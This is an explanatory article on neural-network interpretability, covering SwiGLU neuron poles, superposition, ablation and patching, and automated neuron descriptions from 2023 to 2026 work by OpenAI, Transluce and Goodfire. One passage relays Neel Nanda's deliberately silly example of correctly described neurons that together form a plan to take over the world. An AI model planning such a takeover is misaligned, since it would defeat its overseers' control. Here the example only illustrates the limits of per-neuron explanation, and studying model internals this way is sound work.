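# Scaling AI interpretability beyond single neurons, and making it usable by non-specialists

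## What is being explained: neurons, circuits and behaviour

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. This is needed because developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but do not write its behaviour by hand. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, without any record of what they do. A language model may complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but its developers will not know how it reached that answer.

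Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a network reaches its decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a high standard for this. Someone understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. In the method the paper describes, researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. A bad choice of parts undermines the later steps, so much of the field's debate is about what the parts should be.

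### One token's path through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For the last token of the Dallas prompt, "is", the model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

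Each layer makes two additions. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens; without it, the stream at "is" could never carry anything about Dallas. The MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token's vector alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the arrangement as a running sum:

stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

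After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. Because the blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can calculate how much one block contributed to the score for "Austin", though only approximately, since the model also rescales the vector along the way.

### The neuron and its two poles

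An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons working side by side. In many current models each neuron has three fixed vectors of weights: *g* and *u* for reading, *w* for writing. If *x* is the vector that the layer reads at one token, the neuron's activation is a single number,

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

and the neuron adds *a* times *w* to the residual stream, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out. The dot product *g*·*x* measures how far *x* points along *g*, and likewise for *u*. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the curve *z*/(1 + e^−*z*). It leaves large positive numbers almost alone and flattens negative ones to nearly zero, never going below about −0.28, so *g* acts as a gate on whatever *u* picks up. Engineers call this design SwiGLU. The Llama and OLMo models have it, and Google's Gemma models have a close variant.

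For example, if *g*·*x* is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. When *u*·*x* is 2, the activation is 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times *w* to the stream. When *u*·*x* is −2, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If *g*·*x* is −3 instead, the gate is nearly shut. SiLU gives −0.14, and the same two values of *u*·*x* produce activations of only −0.28 and 0.28.

Older ReLU neurons never have negative activations, so descriptions of them could ignore the sign. With SwiGLU, positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the stream and can also respond to different inputs. Each sign of a neuron's activation is therefore called a neuron pole. The term appears in an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*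 why the poles respond to different inputs. When the gate is well open, SiLU(*g*·*x*) is close to *g*·*x*, so the activation is close to the product of the two readings. That product is large and positive when *x* lies along the sum of *u* and *g*, and large and negative when *x* lies along their difference. The sum and the difference are nearly perpendicular, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every neuron as two units with separate reading directions and opposite outputs.

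Two units per neuron may still be too few. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose *w* lies close to the output direction for "again". From its weights, they expected mostly positive activations. But 67.7% of its activations had the gate positive and the other reading negative, which makes the activation negative, and these tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both readings were negative, which happened 17% of the time, the activation was positive, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The neuron's positive pole therefore mixes this readable case with another, where both readings are positive and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern. A tool that stored only the largest positive activations would have shown them the case with no obvious pattern.

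A neuron does not always write the concept it reads, so a full description has to cover both its input and its output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) distinguishes neurons whose output resembles one of their reading directions, and which therefore strengthen or weaken what they detect, from neurons that write in a direction they do not read.

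### Neuron, circuit, whole model

An explanation of one neuron draws on many texts, so it can describe the kinds of text on which the neuron fires strongly. An explanation of how the model handled one prompt cannot, because it covers only what the neuron did on that prompt. For example, a neuron that helps with a prompt about Dallas might also fire on text about cattle ranching and oil prices, but a trace of the Dallas prompt would not reveal that.

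A circuit is a set of internal units and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, with the units as nodes and causal influence as the weighted links. They count the same neuron at two different tokens as two nodes, and they allow both nodes and links to change with the input. A circuit can show, for example, whether a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas got to Austin by way of Texas. We can't tell this from the model's answers alone, however many we collect, because a model that has memorised the pair Dallas–Austin and a model that first works out the state will reply identically. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing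 those neurons changed the answer.

Whole-model behaviour is what a model does across the range of inputs it may receive. "Will this model ever help with a forged prescription, on any wording?" is a question about whole-model behaviour, and usually the kind a regulator or a hospital would care about. Identifying the circuit behind one refusal does not answer this question, since the model may use a different circuit for the next wording. Sharkey and colleagues trace this gap through the history of the field. One line of work tried to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability tried to explain how a model solves a general class of problems, in the hope that the same mechanism handles many inputs and that understanding it once would explain the model's behaviour on all of them.

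In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) hope to reason about an entire network by understanding each component and how the components interact. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the picture will ever be complete. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* illustrates his worry with a neuron that is correctly described as recognising pointed objects, but could also form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that a list of correct descriptions, one per neuron, leaves out what the neurons do in combination.

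### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A single neuron often seems to stand for several things, which makes neurons, circuits and behaviour harder to explain. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues cite one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

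The best-known explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean a direction in the model's activations that represents one concept. They propose that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, which works tolerably well as long as few features are present at once.

An example with three concepts in two dimensions shows how. Concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. Storing concepts means adding their arrows, which gives a single pair of numbers. Reading a concept back means taking the dot product of that pair with the concept's arrow, then setting any negative result to zero.

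| Concepts present | Stored pair | Raw reading of A, B, C | Reading with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 in the first row is interference from A in the readings of B and C, which the last step removes completely here. When A and B are stored together, each is read back at half strength. When all three are stored, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more occur together in about 1% of the cases where any are present. If each is present half the time, this rises to more than half of those cases.

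Now suppose the two dimensions are neurons. The first activates positively for A and negatively for B and C. The second activates positively for B and negatively for C. Both look polysemantic because they respond to more than one concept, although the second is perfectly readable once we describe its positive and negative activations separately.

Elhage and colleagues found arrangements of this kind by training small networks. They gave one network five features and only two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A space with many dimensions has far more room than a plane, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially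 with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from toy networks to real ones.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity, which can also have other causes. In the simplest case, a model stores two concepts in two neurons, along directions that are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always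 guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up representing two unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues met this problem in practice when they trained models that could not use superposition and still got polysemantic neurons.

Cammarata, who had helped to propose superposition as an explanation, now favours a different one, recursive generalisation. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can also depend on what one counts as a single concept, and they report short, predictive descriptions for neurons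 in a modern model. Whether neurons are readable is therefore an open question again. The question matters in practice because the belief that they are unreadable led many researchers to train second networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and to study the features those networks learn instead of neurons.

### Ablation, patching and steering

When a neuron fires on "Dallas", its activity is correlated with the word. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, an experimenter has to alter that activity while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

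In an ablation, the experimenter removes the unit's contribution. The crude way to do this is to set its activation to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Setting a neuron to 0 when its activation is normally 2 may therefore disrupt the model more than losing the neuron's information would. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes only the information that varies across the dataset, so an experimenter who chooses the dataset well can remove, for example, information about whether a noun is singular or plural and keep the rest of the grammatical information.

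Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value it took on a different prompt. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". In noising, an experimenter runs "The parents", pastes in the unit's activation from "The parent", and checks whether the model still prefers "are". This tests whether the unit is necessary. Denoising tests whether the unit is sufficient, by running "The parent" with the activation from "The parents" and checking whether "are" appears. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes both tests in its patching modes. The two tests can disagree. If either of two neurons can produce the behaviour alone, noising one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter who relies on that test could wrongly conclude that the neuron plays no role.

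In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal project on a small model, patching a single neuron raised the probability of the answer "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but other answers still had most of the probability.

Steering changes what a model does by adding to or amplifying the activation of a unit or direction. Arora and colleagues steered the neurons in their city-to-capital circuit. Successful steering shows that a unit can change the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the unit ordinarily does, because the experimenter may have pushed its activation to a value it never reaches without intervention.

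Each of these experiments covers only a few units and a chosen set of prompts, and requires someone who can write code to access the internals of a running model. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. For interpretability to help explain how models behave in use, its explanations must therefore cover more of the model, and more people must be able to make and check them.

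## Describing one neuron and testing the description

For years, interpretability researchers described neurons by hand. They looked through the inputs on which a neuron fired most strongly and tried to name what those inputs had in common. At one minute per neuron, describing GPT-2 XL alone would take one researcher about two and a half working years. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to write the descriptions. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for descriptions, and his colleague William Saunders worked out how to score them. The scores matter because it is easy to write a plausible description of almost any neuron, and that description may be wrong.

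### Explain, simulate and score

A program runs a large body of text through the model under study, records the neuron's activation at every token, and keeps the passages with the highest activations. A second language model, the explainer, then takes some of these passages as input. According to EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own version, this input is a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation. The explainer outputs a short phrase describing the neuron, such as "mentions of Texas cities".

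Next, a simulator, which is also a language model, tests the description (GPT-4 filled both roles in 2023). The simulator receives the description and a passage, but not the neuron's real activations, and estimates how strongly the neuron fires at each token. If the description is good, the estimates should rise and fall with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations, which is 1 when they move in exact proportion and around 0 when they are unrelated.

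Suppose a neuron fires on the names of Texas cities, but the explainer has described it as "mentions of Dallas". On a five-word sentence, the two lists might look like this:

| | From | Dallas | back | to | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the correlation, first subtract each list's average from its entries. The real activations average 3.2, which leaves −3.2, 4.8, −3.2, −3.2 and 4.8. The simulated ones average 2, which leaves −2, 8, −2, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 48. The squares of the first list add up to 76.8 and those of the second to 80, so

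correlation = 48 / √(76.8 × 80) ≈ 0.61

The description is right about one of the two firings. The simulator predicted 10 where the neuron reached 8, but this doesn't lower the correlation, which ignores scale. The square of the correlation, 37.5% here, is the share of the variation in the real activations that the simulation accounts for.

If the explainer made the opposite mistake and wrote "mentions of cities", the description would get a perfect score on the same sentence, because both cities in it are in Texas. On "From Paris back to Houston", the neuron fires only on "Houston" but the simulator predicts that it will also fire on "Paris", and the correlation is again 0.61. The score doesn't distinguish a description that is too narrow from one that is too broad, and a broad one can score perfectly if the passages contain no counterexamples. Bills and colleagues found overly broad explanations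 in practice, and they credit their co-author Leo Gao with noticing the problem first.

Choosing test passages involves a tradeoff. Random text resembles what the model ordinarily reads, but a selective neuron is inactive on most of it. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, only about 6% of random 64-token passages contain any firing, and the correlation is undefined when every real activation is zero. Passages on which the neuron fires strongly avoid this problem, but they reveal little about how often the description wrongly predicts firing on other text. Mixing the two kinds is a compromise, but the score then depends on the proportions.

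Human judges can also replace the simulator. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) chose to use three raters and 180 inputs for each pair of neuron and description. This cost about $2.20 per pair and still left an expected error of around 20 to 25% in the correlation. At that rate, checking one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

### The 2023 results

Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but acknowledged that most of these neurons were not very interesting. About 5,200 neurons met a looser standard, which required the simulation to account for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. Cammarata uses this count in his October 2026 essay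 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he writes that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A low score may mean that no short phrase fits the neuron, that the explainer missed the right phrase, or that the simulator misapplied it. OpenAI had evidence that the explainer was part of the problem. Scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and more capable explainers scored higher, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The 1.7% therefore reflects GPT-4's skill in 2023 as well as how readable the neurons were. Scores also depended on the model being studied. Changing its activation function improved them, and larger models scored worse, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

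High-scoring descriptions were also unreliable. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came out in May 2023, and by September *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had tested its descriptions more strictly, in two parts. The observational part checks whether the neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. For the imaginary neuron above, "mentions of Dallas" fails because the neuron also fires on Houston, and "mentions of cities" fails because the neuron does not fire on Paris. The intervention part checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept, as it should if the neuron carries the concept causally. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

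OpenAI had expected such problems because its method related a neuron's activation only to the input text. If a neuron fires on full stops, later layers could use its activation to predict a capital letter or to count sentences. The explainer would receive the same tokens and activations in both cases and would presumably write the same description. Because such a description records a correlation, it can fail on texts unlike those in the test, even when its score is high.

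Anthropic's result from the same year looked worse for neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and a human rater scored neurons on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata explains meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight per neuron. Much of the field also shifted from studying neurons to studying sparse autoencoder features.

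But both studies covered old or very small models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the other model has a single layer of 512 neurons to handle everything from legal prose to Korean. OpenAI's findings about later layers made it reasonable to expect that neurons in larger models would be harder to describe. However, a model with more neurons might use each one for a narrower range of text.

Some researchers continued to work on neurons. In 2024 the research lab Transluce automatically described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its researchers described a subset by hand for comparison. On Transluce's own quality measure, the automated descriptions scored higher on average than the human ones, at 0.61 versus 0.55. (The figure 0.61 also appears in the worked example, by coincidence.) Transluce then built the descriptions into an interface for looking up which internal units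 influence a given behaviour.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. This weakened one practical reason for preferring features, which was that neuron circuits would be too large to study. The researchers did not show that anyone could say what each of the hundred neurons does.

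### The cat-and-car neuron

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata revisited the examples that had persuaded researchers, including him, that neurons were hopeless. The best known was a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he, Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and their co-authors had presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts.

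Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says he had looked at the same grid of images hundreds of times without ever spending a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show.

The evidence for the description is a list of other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* says the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

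The pool table and the train are better evidence than the dobermann, because the old description of a cat-and-car neuron would not have predicted those results. A dobermann is neither a cat nor a car, so the old description also predicts that the neuron will be inactive there.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revised version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. That is a more modest claim than Cammarata's statement, quoted by thezvi, that it is not a cat-and-car neuron at all. The two versions predict different responses to a pool-table corner and an equally pointed cat. If the neuron detects only the shape, both should excite it equally. If it also responds to cats and cars themselves, the cat should excite it more. Images that vary the shape and the object independently would show how much each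 contributes.

### A rival to superposition

Examples like the cat-and-car neuron matter because Elhage and colleagues had shown superposition in toy networks and needed evidence that it also occurs in real ones. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes them as saying that their best validation was whether the toy models' predictions matched what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. If researchers misread those observations, the validation is weaker.

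One of those observations was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in InceptionV1 (the same model) in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons that rarely fire together, and that later neurons would read the combination back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads it. In the three-concept example from the first section, storing concepts in overlapping directions was useful only because the network could recover them afterwards, so a combination that nothing recovers is poor evidence of storage. Cammarata thinks it more likely that dogs and cars share neurons because they share visual properties. InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose, whether the object in that pose is a car, a dog or something else. He never saw another circuit that seemed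 to store a concept this way, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

He then tried to find out why the last layer of InceptionV1 had been so hard to read. He retrained the network with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in that layer had been interpretable in the original, but he judged 99 to 100% of them easily interpretable after retraining. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered coarser concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. The smallest versions were not the most jumbled, as they should have been if networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room.

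This is good evidence that superposition was not what made that layer unreadable, but Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easily interpretable. An image classifier may also be under less pressure to use superposition than a language model, which has to handle any subject people write about.

The other part of his explanation is recursive generalisation, through which the "iy" neuron from the first section grew to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata and his co-authors proposed it in 2021, in a subsection of a paper on multimodal neurons, but had not watched neurons grow during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. Their responses spread to closely related inputs, one step at a time.

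Superposition predicts that the things sharing a neuron need have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, and that a second training run could pair them differently. Recursive generalisation predicts that each new thing resembles something the neuron already detects, although the first and last may not resemble each other. An ingenious analyst can find a link between almost any two things, so inventing a story about "iy" after seeing only the finished neuron doesn't test the second idea. Watching the neuron during training does, because it could have started responding to "do it yourself" before "diy", which would have shown that the story was wrong.

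Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron have a factual link that takes work to find. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. It looked like the arbitrary mixture he had been searching for. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali explained the rest. A person who reads neither Bengali nor Base64 would have called this neuron polysemantic, and a simulator that lacked either skill might have made the same mistake.

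None of this rules out superposition, which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced under controlled conditions in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using very wide MLP layers in which only a few neurons could be active at a time. The model's neurons scored 43% better on an automated interpretability test than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and this compression produced superposition of features. So a network can learn to pack features together when it has to fit a known set of them into a dense layer. The experiment doesn't show whether large language models do this in ordinary training. A network trained from scratch may learn coarser concepts instead, as Cammarata's small InceptionV1 models did.

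Korznikov and colleagues also complicate the earlier evidence about sparsity. Bricken and colleagues had concluded from their own sparse models that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models, in which every neuron represents one concept. The sparse transformer's neurons are much more readable than a dense model's, but they can be more readable without being fully monosemantic.

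### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

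A neuron's role can be very specific. One neuron responds to the vindication people feel when something they bought cheaply outperforms a more expensive rival. Cammarata says neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. A description that long would not have fit the 2023 pipeline, which called for short explanations.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend heavily on choices such as which activations to count. The *Titanic* neuron's strong activations are about the ship, but its weak ones also involve voyages in general, steam engines and other technologies of the period. An auditor would therefore find one job by counting only strong activations, but several by counting them all. The tool also mistakenly listed some "unrelated jobs" for this neuron because it considered only the text before each token, when in many of these cases the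 neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but he calls these samples relatively small. He included an overall figure because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Hindustan Times reports that he also went back to GPT-2 XL and, with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty lies in what he counts as one main meaning. OpenAI studied the same neurons in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% cannot be due to a better model. But he did not apply the old standard again, so neither the 70% nor the 90% is directly comparable with the 1.7%.

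### Removing, predicting and simulating activations

The companion paper appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges and colleagues worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers each consist of many small blocks and use only a few of them for any one token. They considered three ways neurons could have been intractable. A single neuron might rarely play an identifiable part in the computation. It might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when it fires.

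They began by removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's expert blocks each time it processed text, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the tokens that actually came next. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This suggests that strong activations carry most of what the model uses. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in its own top 3% or bottom 3%, which is why Tigges and colleagues have to consider both poles.

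If the model barely depends on weak activations, as this result suggests, ignoring those of the *Titanic* neuron is easier to defend against the concern that it merely makes the neuron look tidy. However, a small average loss over all text is compatible with a large loss on a few rare tokens, and removing thousands of weak activations together shows little about the effect of any particular one.

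To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues looked at its connections as well as the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. Two texts on quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The remaining neurons had a small number of modes that mattered. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

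AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, and three tests measured how good the descriptions were. In the first, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is impressive, but it somewhat overstates the quality of the descriptions because random text is an easy contrast. The description "something about ships" would separate most passages about the *Titanic* from random ones, but not from passages about the *Lusitania*. Accuracy of 95% is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron will fire in only about one in six of the flagged passages.

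The second test is a successor to the 2023 simulation test, with a better scoring method. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions. They then replaced its activations with simulated ones, which a model had produced token by token from the description alone, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range of strong activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Unlike correlation, this measure gives more weight to errors on tokens where the model depends on the neuron. A description that fits the text but has nothing to do with the neuron's effect would repair very little.

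For the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text. Some of it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that fits past examples only by accident would be unlikely to produce such text. However, the test checks only what the neuron fires on, and a description could pass while missing a second pattern the neuron responds to.

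### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata and a critic can agree on every text that makes the "iy" neuron fire and still disagree about how many jobs it has. Cammarata counts one job with offshoots, because each extension grew out of the last. The critic counts at least two, because a pair of letters and a phrase about home repairs are different things. More data about the neuron would not settle this, since they disagree about how to count. But if the definition is so loose that any chain of associations qualifies as one job, then nearly every neuron has one job and the 90% figure is not very informative.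 Cammarata doesn't think that much in interpretability depends on the exact count. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron.

The dispute is less serious than it looks for someone who wants to use the descriptions. They need to know whether a description covers the cases that matter and how long it has to be to do so. On either view, the label "iy" is inadequate because it omits that the neuron also fires on "do it yourself", and a label that lists both is adequate.

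Tigges and colleagues respond in roughly this way in the November paper. They treat similarity of meaning as secondary and instead count modes in the circuits and test whether short descriptions predict the activations. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the number of modes is less subjective than the number of meanings, although it still depends on how similar two patterns have to be before an analyst groups them together. Their results are not evidence for or against the essay's 90% figure, because they study a different model and count something else.

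Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he said that the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. This is partly fair as a comment on the October essay. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, it had not been peer reviewed, and much of its force comes from striking examples, which cannot replace an evaluation that the hypothesis might have failed. The November paper includes such evaluations, in which poor descriptions would have done badly at detection and repaired little of the damage from ablation. However, the paper is not an independent check, since all its authors, including Cammarata, write for Goodfire. The new descriptions still need independent testing, especially since the 2023 descriptions looked much worse once *Rigorously Assessing Natural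 Language Explanations of Neurons* had tested them.

The November paper does less to address Nanda's other worry, that neurons with correct individual descriptions may do something unexpected in combination. Its case studies trace how some neurons work within circuits, but its main tests examine one neuron at a time. It does not address how much remains to be understood. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

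## What neuron descriptions leave unexplained

Even with an accurate description of what kind of text makes each neuron in a language model fire, researchers could not explain how the model reached a particular answer. Some of the missing information would be easy to add, such as what each neuron writes when it fires. Other information would be harder to add because it concerns how neurons act together or involves components that are not neurons.

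### What a neuron contributes when it fires

Transluce's descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cover what makes each neuron fire. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters can write them, which keeps the cost low (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). But these descriptions can miss the most useful fact about a neuron.

One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the model's 32 layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of the neuron does not include "John", so someone searching the descriptions for that name would miss the neuron.

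This neuron makes "John" more likely both in text about hacking software and in scripture. It looks polysemantic if we judge it by those texts alone, because they have little in common. The gate opens only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of −*w* to the residual stream. An analyst who decoded *w* and forgot the sign would think that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

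Shone and Dunlap did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on 23 November 2026. They revisited three reasons researchers had given up on neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept can change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

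A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs is less of a problem if its output is the same each time. A neuron can only write multiples of one vector, *w*, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. If *w* pointed halfway between "John" and "tariff", then whenever the neuron fired for a Gospel, it would also push the model towards talking about tariffs, and other neurons would have to cancel that push. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

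This is encouraging, but it does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because the John neuron passes this test even though it fires on two unrelated subjects. Someone also has to decide which concepts count as unrelated, and Cammarata and Nanda disagree about nearly the same question.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters because whatever layer 5 writes to the residual stream is still there at layer 25, unless something in between cancels it. If layer 25 represented concepts differently, an analyst would need a separate dictionary for each layer to read what the neurons write. Since the meaning stays roughly the same, one dictionary might cover most of the model.

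They also confirmed that facts are distributed across neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. A fact can still be readable, though, because the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to it. For the capital of Texas, these might be neurons for Texas, Austin or state government.

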